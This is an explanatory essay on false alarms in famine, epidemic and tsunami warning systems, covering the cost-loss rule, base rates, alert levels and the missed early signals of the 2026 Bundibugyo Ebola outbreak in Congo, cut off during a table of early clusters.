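# False alarms in famine, epidemic and tsunami warning systems, and what they teach about warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

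## How the three warning systems work and what counts as a false alarm

An early warning system gathers signs that a disaster may be coming and turns them into a message early enough for people to act. Two overlapping international systems warn of famine. One is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and the other is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale of hunger that governments and aid agencies apply together. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, raises the alarm about epidemics under a treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR). The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sends tsunami forecasts to countries around the Pacific, and each country then decides whether to warn its own coast. People set up or rebuilt each system after a disaster caught them unprepared,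 and each has since had false alarms.

### Famine

During the famine of 1983 to 1985, large amounts of aid reached Ethiopia only after television had shown crowds of starving people. The Ethiopian government was then slow to distribute the food, and between 400,000 and 1 million people died, according to Government Executive's *Using Social and Environmental Data to Pinpoint the Next Food Crisis* (2013). In 1985 USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, created FEWS NET to get food aid moving sooner in future famines.

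FEWS NET analysts combine rainfall, harvest, market, conflict and nutrition data and publish maps of the hunger they think most likely four and eight months ahead. Governments and relief agencies must then buy food, ship it and find trucks. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET usually gives six to nine months' notice of a major crisis, while FEWS NET describes forecasts up to twelve months ahead. Contractors and US science agencies do the work. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and the State Department took over FEWS NET on 1 July of that year, according to *Early Warning System for Food Security*, a page of the US Geological Survey, which supplies satellite data.

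The IPC is younger, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization first used it in Somalia in 2004. CNBC Africa reports that Nicholas Haan and other aid workers sketched the method in about a month. It sorts areas into five phases, from minimal hunger (phase 1) to famine (phase 5), using thresholds for food shortage, malnutrition and deaths. Officials, UN staff and charities in a country study the evidence together and have to agree on the phase. FEWS NET uses the same phases and methods but does not need the agreement of national partners. Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, told NPR in 2025 that this independence is valuable because the IPC relies on the host government, and a government that wants to hide a famine can manipulate what UN agencies get to see.

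Neither body declares a famine. According to the partnership's factsheet, IPC (2024), governments and international agencies make that declaration, and many people have already died by the time they do. The early warning therefore comes from the projections for the coming months, while a finding that famine exists now is closer to a measurement.

### Epidemics

European states wrote the first international disease rules in the nineteenth century, mainly to keep out cholera and later plague and yellow fever. WHO took over those rules in 1951, and by 1995 the list of diseases they covered had shrunk to the same three (Phelan and Gostin 2025, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*). Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new disease that spread internationally in 2002 and 2003, was not on the list. Governments rewrote the treaty in 2005 to cover health hazards of any kind,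 and 196 states are now party to it.

The same revision created the formal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). WHO's director-general declares one when an outbreak threatens other countries and may need a joint response. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might qualify. The director-general must consult the affected country before declaring an emergency but does not need its consent. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general takes the question to a committee of outside experts.

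Health ministries, border officials and hospitals around the world then have to act, typically within days to weeks, although the advice WHO issues with the alarm is not binding. People somewhere are already ill when an epidemic warning goes out, so the warning is early only for places the disease has not yet reached.

### Tsunamis

In 1923, Thomas Jaggar, a volcano scientist in Hawaii, tried to warn the harbourmaster at Hilo about a possible tsunami. The harbourmaster did not take the warning seriously, and at least one fisherman died. The United States built an official warning system only after a tsunami from the Aleutian Islands killed 158 people in Hawaii in 1946, and the system began work in 1949. Pacific countries pooled their efforts after a tsunami from Chile killed people in Hawaii and Japan in 1960, according to *Tsunami Warning Center History* by NOAA, the US ocean and weather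 agency that runs the centre.

UNESCO's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) describes the centre's response to a typical earthquake. Instruments near the earthquake trigger an alarm in Hawaii about two minutes after the shock. Analysts have a first location, depth and magnitude by minute eight, and the centre sends its first message at minute ten. A forecast of wave heights follows after about forty minutes, because it depends on knowing how the fault moved. This gives distant coasts ample time. When a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in Russia in July 2025, the centre sent its first message after ten minutes and kept sending bulletins for 26 hours, until the waves had reached Chile. Close to the source, the first message can come too late. The 2009 tsunami reached parts of Samoa and Tonga between five and fifteen minutes after the shaking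 stopped, and people that close have to treat the shaking itself as the warning.

Until 2014 the centre assigned each country a "warning" or a "watch". These labels sometimes contradicted the alert chosen by the country's own scientists, which caused confusion, and member states agreed to drop them. The centre now forecasts wave heights, and only the national tsunami centres decide on the alert. UNESCO's reason is sovereignty, since each country is responsible for the safety of its own population. Police, lifeguards and civil defence officers then clear the beaches or evacuate the coast.

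The four bodies differ most in who pays for them and who can get in the way.

| Body | Who issues the warning | Who funds it | Typical lead time | Who can overrule or block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | Its own analysts | US State Department (USAID until 2025) | Six to nine months | The State Department, which can pause reports on a country |
| IPC | National working groups, by consensus; governments and agencies make any declaration | Donor governments; Britain and USAID were important early co-funders | Months, for projections | An independent review committee can reject a famine finding; a host government can shut the process out, as Ethiopia did in 2021 |
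| WHO | The director-general | Member states and other donors | Days to weeks | No government has a veto, but states can ignore the advice |
| Pacific Tsunami Warning Center and national centres | The Hawaii centre forecasts; national centres warn | The US government; each country pays for its own centre | Minutes to hours | Each national centre can set a higher or lower alert than the forecast implies |

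### From signal to action

A warning in any of these fields passes through the same six steps: people or instruments detect a signal, someone reports it to the body that can judge it, analysts classify how serious it is, an authority publishes the result, the authority revises or cancels it as evidence arrives, and people act. The fields differ in which step is most likely to fail.

Tsunami detection and reporting are almost automatic. Close to 500 seismic stations send the centre their data, most of it within a minute, and no government has to decide whether to share it. Reporting is harder for epidemics, because a government that admits an outbreak may lose trade and visitors. WHO can act on rumours and press reports, but it must first ask the country to verify them, and the treaty restricts what it may tell other governments in the meantime. WHO's channels reflect this restriction, with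 a secure website for officials of member states and bulletins such as the Disease Outbreak News for the public, according to its *Alert and response*. Famine analysts face difficulties later, when partners must agree on a phase or when a funder can stop publication.

The fifth step is ending the warning. The Hawaii centre sends a final message once the threat has passed for most places, but waves can continue in a closed bay for hours, so local officials tell people when they can go back. WHO's recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. Famine warnings seldom have a clear end; a new map replaces the old one.

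Very few signals reach the fourth step. WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) reports that its surveillance systems analysed over 1.2 million signals in 2024 and that staff verified 494 public health threats among them, or about one in 2,400. PAHO's *Epidemic intelligence* reports that staff at PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, screen over 2 million pieces of information a year. In 2024 they found 1,418 potential signals and recorded 150 events, of which 92 proved to be real public health events. For tsunamis, Kong, who directs the International Tsunami Information Center, reports that the Hawaii centre had more than 2,000 earthquake alarms and issued 68 bulletins saying there was no threat and 6 tsunami warnings.

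These figures show why it matters which alarms one counts. An alarm that wakes a duty analyst and turns out to be false is routine work that takes an hour of the analyst's night. The false alarms that matter for public trust are published warnings that people outside the centre were supposed to act on.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

Since a warning either goes out or does not, and harm either follows or does not, there are four possible outcomes.

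A hit is a warning followed by the harm it predicted, whether or not people act on the warning. The warnings of the 1960 tsunami in Hawaii were a hit, but the tsunami still killed dozens of people there. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that some people ignored the warnings and stayed on low ground.

A miss is harm that occurs with no warning, or with a warning that came too late or was too weak to use. In December 2004 a tsunami from an earthquake off Sumatra killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, which had no regional warning system at the time.

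A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur. On 7 May 1986, officials evacuated Hawaii's coasts after an earthquake in the Aleutians. The state government sent everyone home at once, and there was a huge traffic jam on the coast road when the tsunami arrived. The tsunami did no serious damage. A false alarm may still have been reasonable on the evidence available, so the term implies no criticism of the people who issued the warning.

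A correct silence is the absence of a warning when no harm comes. Correct silences are by far the most common outcome and almost nobody records them, but silence can still alarm people. On 15 October 2006, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake shook Hawaii and knocked out power in Honolulu, for days in some places. It was too weak to meet the threshold for a tsunami warning, so the tsunami warning centre issued none, and people who had felt the shaking heard nothing. The centre concluded that it should tell the public when an earthquake has not produced a tsunami.

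### When a small wave arrives

The 1986 case is hard to classify because a tsunami did reach Hawaii. *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis* (McCreery, Weinstein and Kong, 2025), a set of training slides for warning officers, advises calling such an event a "non-destructive tsunami" rather than a "false alarm". It counts three of four evacuations in Hawaii as responses to non-destructive tsunamis. The false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that prove false) is therefore 75 per cent if a warning counts as false when the tsunami does no harm, but zero if it counts as false only when no tsunami arrives.

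Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. The count based on whether a tsunami came tests how well scientists understood the earthquake. Families who spent the afternoon in a traffic jam will judge the warning by whether they needed to leave, and the count based on harm is the better guide to the burden of false alarms. Changing the name doesn't reduce that burden, though it may help people see why the officials acted.

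More precise forecasts help. UNESCO's guide describes the centre's old procedures as "extremely conservative" and reports that most places under a warning never saw a destructive wave. Since 2014, the forecasts have sorted expected waves into bands divided at 0.3, 1 and 3 metres above the tide. If the forecast is 0.3 to 1 metre, officials can clear the beaches and harbours without evacuating the town. If a half-metre wave then arrives, the warning was correct by either count.

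### When the warning prevents the harm

The better the response to a warning, the more the warning looks like a mistake, a problem known as the prevention paradox. In 2016 FEWS NET helped alert the world to a massive drought in Ethiopia, and Ethiopian and American officials began moving food into place six months before the worst of it. De Waal says that more people were affected than in any other Ethiopian food crisis, but that nobody died or had to leave home in search of food. It is hard to believe that nobody died in a crisis of that size, but there was no repeat of the famine of the 1980s. Someone who looked only at the forecast and the outcome would see a warning of disaster followed by no disaster, as in a false alarm.

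By October 2024 the IPC counted four confirmed famines in the previous fifteen years, in Somalia (2011), South Sudan (2017 and 2020) and Sudan (2024). It had also projected famines in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Palestine in 2024, none of which had been confirmed. Counting all three projections as false alarms would penalise the analysts for any aid the projections helped to bring in, but counting them all as successes would excuse any error. The IPC distinguishes a projection of famine, which describes the most likely course of events, from a "risk of famine", which describes a bad scenario with a realistic chance of happening. The absence of famine after a risk statement therefore does not show that the statement was wrong.

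Checking the steps between a warning and the predicted harm can help distinguish a prevented disaster from a false alarm. In Ethiopia, the drought came as forecast and food was sent, so prevention is the likelier explanation for the absence of famine. If good rains had come instead, the warning would count as a false alarm. This check requires separate records of the hazard and the response, and it is harder in a war, when analysts may be unable to reach the people affected.

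Tsunami warnings are easier to check than famine or epidemic warnings, because evacuation doesn't change the wave and tide gauges can still measure its height. Food aid and quarantine change the outcome that analysts forecast, so judging the accuracy of a famine or epidemic warning that people heeded always depends partly on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

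## Why a good warning system still gives false alarms

Three of four evacuations in Hawaii were for waves that did no harm, and *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products* (Bernard and Titov, 2015) gives the same false alarm ratio, 75 per cent, for the older Pacific system as a whole. Some of those false alarms came from crude forecasts, and better instruments have since reduced their number. Any forecaster would have raised the others, for two reasons that also apply to famines and epidemics. Disasters are rare compared with the events that resemble them, and missing one usually does far more harm than raising an unnecessary alarm.

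### Measuring the errors

Suppose a warning centre examines 10,000 undersea earthquakes, and 1 per cent of them cause a dangerous tsunami. Its test flags 99 per cent of the dangerous earthquakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Of the 100 dangerous earthquakes, the centre warns of 99 and misses one. Of the 9,900 harmless ones, 495 set off a warning and 9,405 do not. Forecasters use four ratios to describe results like these.

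| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 99 ÷ 100 = 99% |
| False positive rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) | 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits) | 495 ÷ 594 = 83% |
| Share of warnings that prove right | hits ÷ (false alarms + hits) | 99 ÷ 594 = 17% |

Only one warning in six is right, although the test is wrong about just one dangerous earthquake in a hundred and one harmless earthquake in twenty. Harmless earthquakes outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a much larger number than all the dangerous ones together. In general, if *b* is the share of events that are dangerous (the base rate), *h* the hit rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

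share of warnings that prove right = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent barely helps, since only 100 of 595 warnings would then be right. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent would make half the warnings right. If the base rate were 10 per cent instead of 1, about 69 per cent of the original test's warnings would be right. Warnings from the same test are therefore more likely to be right where the danger is more common.

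Many writers use "false alarm rate" for either the second or the third measure in the table, and the two can differ greatly. Bernard and Titov's 75 per cent is a false alarm ratio. The Hawaii centre's false positive rate is much lower. Even if all six of its warnings had been false, only about one earthquake alarm in 330 would have led to a false warning.

A false alarm ratio alone is also weak evidence of how well forecasters did. In 2006 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticised the number of false tsunami alarms, having found that all 16 warnings of the previous 23 years were false (South Carolina Public Radio, 2006). If no destructive tsunami reached a US coast in those years, every warning was bound to be false, and forecasters could have avoided false alarms only by issuing no warnings.

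### The cost-loss rule

Dangerous and harmless events can produce similar evidence. An earthquake's size, for example, is a poor guide to the size of the tsunami. If a warning centre relies on earthquake size, lowering its threshold catches more tsunamis but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better evidence reduces false alarms and missed tsunamis at once. In November 2003, after an earthquake in the Aleutians, data from two deep-ocean buoys indicated a wave of only 0.3 metres in Hawaii, and officials called off the alert. AP's *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System* put the saving at $68 million. According to an estimate in NOAA's *Tsunamis*, better forecasts had spared Hawaii at least three unnecessary evacuations by 2011, saving about $200 million. Developing the buoys cost $10 million.

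For any given quality of evidence, the right threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for this, which Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain with Aesop's fable. If the villagers run to the flock they pay a cost *C*, whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home they pay nothing when there is no wolf and lose *L* when there is. When the probability of a wolf is *p*, staying at home costs *pL* on average, so running is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

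*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

In Roulston and Smith's analysis of the boy who cried wolf, answering an alarm costs $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and losing three sheep costs $600 (at $200 each). The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10 per cent. If most of his alarms were close to that threshold, nearly nine in ten would be false and the villagers would still gain by answering them, but in the fable they stop responding after two or three false alarms.

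*L* is the loss that acting avoids, which can be much less than the total loss. Evacuation saves people but doesn't protect buildings. *Estimated Average Annualized Tsunami Losses for the United States* (2025), from the US disaster agency FEMA, estimates that tsunamis will cause about $92 million a year in building damage in Hawaii, the most of any state. It estimates no deaths there from distant tsunamis, because residents have time to walk to safety after a warning. Only the deaths that would occur without an evacuation count towards its value.

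### What an evacuation of Hawaii has to save

The most quoted figure for *C* comes from the 1986 evacuation. *Community disruptions and business costs for distant tsunami evacuations* (Wood, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate of $86.2 million in 2016 dollars for evacuating Waikiki, or about $112 million in 2024 dollars. If three warnings in four are false, officials order four evacuations for every destructive tsunami, at a total cost of about $448 million. Evacuating on every warning is therefore worth the cost only if it avoids more than that much harm from each destructive tsunami.

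US agencies convert lives into money with a "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, $448 million is equivalent to about 33 lives. The same calculation in 2016 dollars, using the 2016 value of $9.9 million, gives 35.

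Nine tsunamis have killed 293 people in Hawaii since 1812, according to NOAA (2023), an average of about 33 each. The average is a poor guide, since 158 of those people died in 1946 and 61 in 1960, while the 1952 tsunami wrecked piers and houses but killed nobody. The 1946 deaths are the best evidence of what an evacuation can save, because nobody gave a warning. At today's official value of a life, they amount to about $2.2 billion, enough to pay for 19 evacuations. The 1960 deaths happened despite a warning, so they show that a warning can fall well short of preventing the full loss. *Hawaii End-to-End Tsunami Warning* (Kong, 2023) attributes 49 of the 293 deaths to local tsunamis, which may leave people only minutes to get away.

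Past death tolls probably understate how many people a tsunami could kill now. FEMA cites a 2007 study that counted more than 80,000 residents in Hawaii's standard evacuation zone, along with 67,000 employees and 50,000 visitors a day. Thirty-three lives is about one in 2,400 of the residents alone. A tsunami that floods this zone without warning would very likely kill more than 33 people, so evacuating four times for each real tsunami seems reasonable.

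The cost of an evacuation is uncertain, though. Wood and colleagues also cite a 1977 estimate of only $3.0 million, in 2016 dollars, for a three-hour evacuation on a working day. At that price, four evacuations would cost $12 million, and saving two lives would more than cover them. After the 2010 evacuation, the Honolulu Advertiser listed costs to the four main counties that add up to about $763,000, mostly overtime and lost office revenue. That total leaves out losses from closed shops and hotels, which make up most of the larger figures. The false alarm ratio is also uncertain, because Hawaii has evacuated too few times to establish it. If nine warnings in ten were false, the break-even point would rise to about 82 lives.

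This calculation covers all the evacuations together, so it doesn't show that each one was worthwhile. The benefits of a few strong warnings can outweigh the cost of others that officials should never have issued. To decide whether to evacuate after a single doubtful earthquake, officials need the rule in its original form. If an evacuation costs $112 million and would prevent a disaster like the one in 1946, it is worthwhile once the probability of such a disaster passes about 5 per cent.

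### Cheap steps, permanent losses and unknown odds

When *C* ÷ *L* is small, officials should take a step on weak evidence. Clearing a beach causes little disruption, so a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous wave may be enough, and lifeguards who clear it a hundred times for one such wave have made no mistake. *C* is lower still if officials can reverse the step. If they cancel after an hour, they cause only an hour of disruption, so *C* should be the cost they expect to incur before better evidence arrives.

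Few steps can be completely undone. In July 2025, Japan told over two million people to leave the coast after the Kamchatka earthquake. One woman died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground, ten people in Hokkaido were injured and 11 had heat exhaustion, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025). Deaths like this should be counted in *C*, at the same value as the deaths in *L*.

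Permanent losses lower the threshold for acting. A shop can recover some of the sales it loses during an evacuation, which reduces *C*, but no later gain offsets a death, so *L* is not reduced. The rule also uses averages, which suit someone who faces the same choice many times and can absorb a bad result. A village that would starve without its flock can't rely on good years to make up for a bad one, so it has reason to act even when the probability is below *C* ÷ *L*.

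This argument fails if *L* is infinite, because the threshold then falls to zero and every rumour justifies every precaution. No government could treat every signal that WHO's systems pick up as the start of a pandemic. However great the possible harm, officials have to choose which signals to act on, because a costly response to one leaves less money and attention for the next.

Analysts often cannot put a number on *p*. They can still work out the threshold, *C* ÷ *L*, and then ask whether *p* is probably above or below it. If the threshold is 5 per cent and the experts' estimates run from 10 to 50 per cent, officials should evacuate despite the disagreement. If the estimates run from 1 to 10 per cent, the disagreement affects the decision, and it is worth paying for another measurement or taking a cheaper step in the meantime.

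Checking whether events given a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time takes a far longer record than most famine or tsunami forecasters have. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers who find no wolf decide that the boy's probabilities were wrong, although he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. Even if the chance of a wolf was 5 per cent each time, twenty warnings in a row would pass without a wolf about 36 per cent of the time.

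### If false alarms make people stop responding

So far the rule assumes that everyone obeys a warning. Roulston and Smith drop that assumption and let *q* stand for the share of people who comply. They suppose that compliance falls as the centre lowers its warning threshold *w*, because a lower threshold means more false alarms, and they write

*q* = *w*^λ,

where λ (lambda) measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everyone always complies. The larger λ is, the faster people drop out as the threshold comes down.

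In one case, acting costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, so the ordinary rule is to warn whenever the probability of disaster is at least 1 per cent. If people have a fairly mild intolerance of false alarms (λ = 0.2), only about 40 per cent would respond to warnings issued that often. About 79 per cent would respond if the threshold were 30 per cent, which is roughly the best threshold in this case. People would get no warning when the probability was between 1 and 30 per cent, but average costs would fall by more than half.

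Suppose that λ is 1, that every forecast probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, and that acting costs almost nothing. The share of people who respond is then *w*, and the warnings cover a part of the expected loss proportional to 1 − *w*². The centre prevents the most harm when *w*(1 − *w*²) is largest, at *w* = 1 ÷ √3, or about 58 per cent. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a 60 per cent threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

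Roulston and Smith's result gives only limited support for high thresholds, because the large gains require an event that forecasters can often predict with confidence. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts costs by less than 5 per cent, because there are few strong warnings for people to respond to. Famines, pandemics and destructive tsunamis are closer to this case. The formula for compliance is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith call the real relationship "poorly understood". They note that people watch what their neighbours do, which the formula leaves out. Field studies of whether people tire of warnings give mixed results, so a centre that raises its threshold to protect its credibility will miss more events and may not gain any credibility.

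Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish the probability. A forecaster who says only "evacuate" or nothing has to guess what evacuating would cost people and how many false alarms they will tolerate. If people are given the probability, they can set their own thresholds for acting. A hospital that needs eight hours to move its patients should act at a different probability from a surfer who needs five minutes. Bolton and Katok (2017), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, report from earlier studies that people make better decisions with stated probabilities than with a single best guess, though not the best possible ones.

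### Several thresholds instead of one

Most warning systems use a few levels, each with an action attached, which give more detail than a single alarm but less than a full probability. Levels can rank severity, as the IPC's five phases do, or likelihood, as when the IPC distinguishes a projection of famine from a risk of famine.

An example with invented figures shows the gain. Suppose a dangerous wave would do $2,000 million of avoidable harm. Evacuating the coast would cost $112 million and prevent all of that harm, while clearing only the beaches and harbours would cost $5 million and prevent $500 million of it. The table gives the average cost of each choice in millions of dollars, including any harm it fails to prevent.

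| Chance of a dangerous wave | Do nothing | Clear beaches | Evacuate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 12.5 | 112 | Do nothing |
| 3% | 60 | 50 | 112 | Clear beaches |
| 6% | 120 | 95 | 112 | Clear beaches |
| 20% | 400 | 305 | 112 | Evacuate |

If evacuation were the only option, officials should order it at any probability above 5.6 per cent. They would do nothing at 3 per cent, leaving swimmers in the water, and empty the coast at 6 per cent. With two levels of warning, they would clear the beaches from 1 per cent and evacuate from about 7 per cent. The evacuation threshold rises because, once the beaches are clear, evacuating costs a further $107 million and prevents a further $1,500 million of harm if a tsunami comes. Adding the lower level reduces both needless evacuations and the number of people in danger, even though the forecast is no better.

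Matching the evacuation zone to the expected tsunami can spare many people from evacuating unnecessarily. Wood and colleagues modelled a tsunami reaching California from a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Chile. Evacuating only the areas this tsunami could flood, instead of the zone drawn for the worst case from any source, would spare about 179,000 residents and 159,000 employees from leaving and avoid about $122 million of business disruption over a day and a half. The smaller zones are meant for waves that take more than four hours to arrive. With less time, California's planners prefer to evacuate the maximum zone to avoid confusion.

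Hawaii grades its tsunami alerts both by zone and by level. People in the red zones must leave under any tsunami warning, and those in the yellow zones only for an extreme tsunami, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of Defense. *29 July 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami* (McCreery, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) records how the alert level changed during that event. Eight minutes after the earthquake the state was under a watch, and Honolulu told residents to get ready and look up their zone. An hour later, officials issued a warning and ordered people to evacuate the standard zone. By 10.38 that night they had reduced the warning to an advisory, which told people only to stay out of the water, and they ended it the next morning.

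Honolulu's review found that the two zones on the tsunami map had confused many people and that 92 per cent of the vehicle traffic on Oahu during the jam was unnecessary (Angarone 2026, *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic*). A commentator in Civil Beat (2025) complained that sirens sounded every hour across the whole island although the updated forecast was for very modest waves. Each added warning level saves money only if people can tell which one applies to them. The review recommends that maps sent out during a warning show only the zone that people have to leave.

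## How signals are missed: the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak and other blind spots

Officials can use the cost-loss rule to decide how to act on evidence of danger, but sometimes the evidence never reaches them. There may be nobody collecting data where the harm begins. The sensors may be designed for the last crisis and unable to detect the new one. Or a signal may arrive that nobody has a duty to follow up. All three problems contributed to the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

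### From the first deaths to a diagnosis

Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. Congo had recorded 16 outbreaks before 2026, 15 of them caused by the Zaire species. Bundibugyo virus, which scientists first identified in Uganda in 2007, caused the other, in 2012. There was no licensed vaccine or treatment for it when it returned.

Nobody knows exactly when the 2026 outbreak began. In May, WHO officials said the virus had circulated for "a couple months" before anyone identified it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By August, WHO's Africa director had put the start in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) adds that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid, and that the February date came from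 genetic sequencing. Sequencing dates an outbreak by counting the mutations that separate virus samples, so February is an estimate, not the date of a known first patient.

*Notes from the Field* (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first recognised clusters were among health workers. Four died within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in Ituri province. Mukesh Kapila, a former UN official, dates these deaths to April in his column *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), though WHO's account gives no date. Another health worker died on 24 April in Bunia, the provincial capital. Bonnerot, Kasongo and colleagues reported for Reuters on 18 May that, according to Congo's health minister, mourners touched the body, believing a mystical illness had caused the death, and cases then "start to explode". *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*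 (Akem and Oben, 2026) gives 24 April as the day the first known patient fell ill, not the day of death.

Officials sent samples to the laboratory in Bunia, which tested them on GeneXpert, an automated machine that detects a virus's genetic material. The laboratory's cartridge detects only the Zaire species. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, director of Congo's national biomedical research institute in Kinshasa, told NPR's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* that the laboratory ran the first samples on 30 April. Those samples and later ones tested negative. Other accounts date the first negative samples to 5 May.

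On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, according to its *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). The alert included the deaths of the four health workers. A former mayor of the town told Reuters that six to eight people were dying there each day. Investigators were in the field on 12 and 13 May. On 14 May the Kinshasa institute tested 13 samples and found an Ebola virus other than Zaire in eight of them. Sequencing showed that it was Bundibugyo. The government declared an outbreak on 15 May, and WHO's director-general declared an international emergency that weekend.

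Congo then had 246 suspected cases. According to Think Global Health (2026), no earlier Ebola outbreak was so large when the authorities announced it, and the West African epidemic was a fifth of that size when it became public in March 2014. Travellers carried the virus to Uganda, which recorded 20 cases before its outbreak ended by late August. In Congo the outbreak is still growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases, including 6,209 deaths, up to 2 December. Only the West African epidemic was larger, with more than 28,600 cases.

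### What a negative test rules out

Muyembe told Reuters that the Bunia laboratory set its negative samples aside. "The reflex should have been to contact Kinshasa", he said, because Bunia did not have the sequencing equipment to identify other species. When staff did send samples, they arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C, and in quantities so small that the institute could run only a few tests.

A negative result is evidence only against what the test can detect. Suppose that when health workers start dying there is a 20 per cent chance that an Ebola virus is responsible. Suppose also that 15 Ebola outbreaks in 16 are of the Zaire species, as in Congo's past, and that the test never misses Zaire. After a negative result, the chance of Ebola is

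(0.2 × 1/16) ÷ (0.2 × 1/16 + 0.8) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

That is a large fall, and a doctor would be right to think Ebola less likely. But all of the remaining 1.5 per cent belongs to species the test cannot detect, so repeating the test doesn't reduce it. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory in Bunia had 20 negative samples from the Rwampara district. Twenty negatives look far more convincing than one, but they were no evidence against Bundibugyo.

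Negative tests for other diseases then make a rare Ebola species more likely again. Akem and Oben record that early samples were also negative for malaria, cholera, plague, dengue, mpox and COVID-19. If such tests would have caught nine in ten of the other possible causes, the chance of Ebola in the example rises from 1.5 to about 14 per cent.

Sending a chilled blood sample to Kinshasa costs very little compared with an Ebola epidemic, so under the cost-loss rule even a 1.5 per cent chance justified sending it. The cases should have stayed open until someone found a cause.

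It is harder to say how much the misleading test contributed to the outbreak. If the virus began spreading in February and the first negative result came on 30 April, the two weeks from that result to 14 May were less than a fifth of the time it spread unrecognised. But WHO officials date a superspreading event, possibly a funeral, to 5 May, within those two weeks. The Kinshasa institute needed only 16 hours to sequence the virus, so a sample sent promptly on 30 April might have led to a diagnosis at about the time of that event.

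### A sensor tuned to the last crisis

The makers of the GeneXpert cartridge had good reasons for targeting the Zaire species. Most field tests for Ebola were developed during or after outbreaks of that species, especially the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, according to MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026). The smaller Bundibugyo outbreaks never created much demand for a test. Akande and colleagues cite a database of 94 products in development against Ebola and related viruses, none of which specifically targets Bundibugyo.

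GeneXpert, Congo's most common testing machine, is also a closed system that runs only its manufacturer's cartridges, so it could not test for Bundibugyo until the company made a suitable one. Congo already had another machine, RadiOne, which laboratories used for mpox, and its manufacturer sold kits that detect Bundibugyo. The institute in Kinshasa used one of these kits, but Bunia did not have them. Since the equipment existed, the failure was mainly one of money and distribution. By the autumn, 19 laboratories could test for the virus, and together they processed more than 3,000 samples a day.

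Akande and colleagues argue that if every machine had a Bundibugyo cartridge, the machines would still miss the next unexpected species. They prefer tests that detect a whole family of viruses, or all the common causes of a set of symptoms, followed by sequencing at a regional laboratory. These broader tests cost more per cartridge, but doctors would also use them in ordinary years, on patients with malaria or typhoid.

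Tsunami forecasters have had the same kind of trouble, for example when Japan's rapid method underestimated the size of the 2011 earthquake. In each case the instrument worked as designed, and the danger came from reading a result outside the range it was designed for. A laboratory report of "Zaire species not detected; other Ebola species not tested" would be harder to misread than "Ebola negative".

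### Four clusters without a diagnosis

There may have been earlier chances to notice the Bundibugyo outbreak. BEACON, a programme at Boston University, collects and openly publishes reports of disease from local media and public authorities. In *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) reviewed its reports for March and April and found four clusters of illness that resembled viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola.

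| Reported | Place | People ill | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case | Never published |
| 10 March | Kasaï, Congo | One death; neighbours reportedly had similar symptoms | Negative for Ebola, according to unofficial reports |
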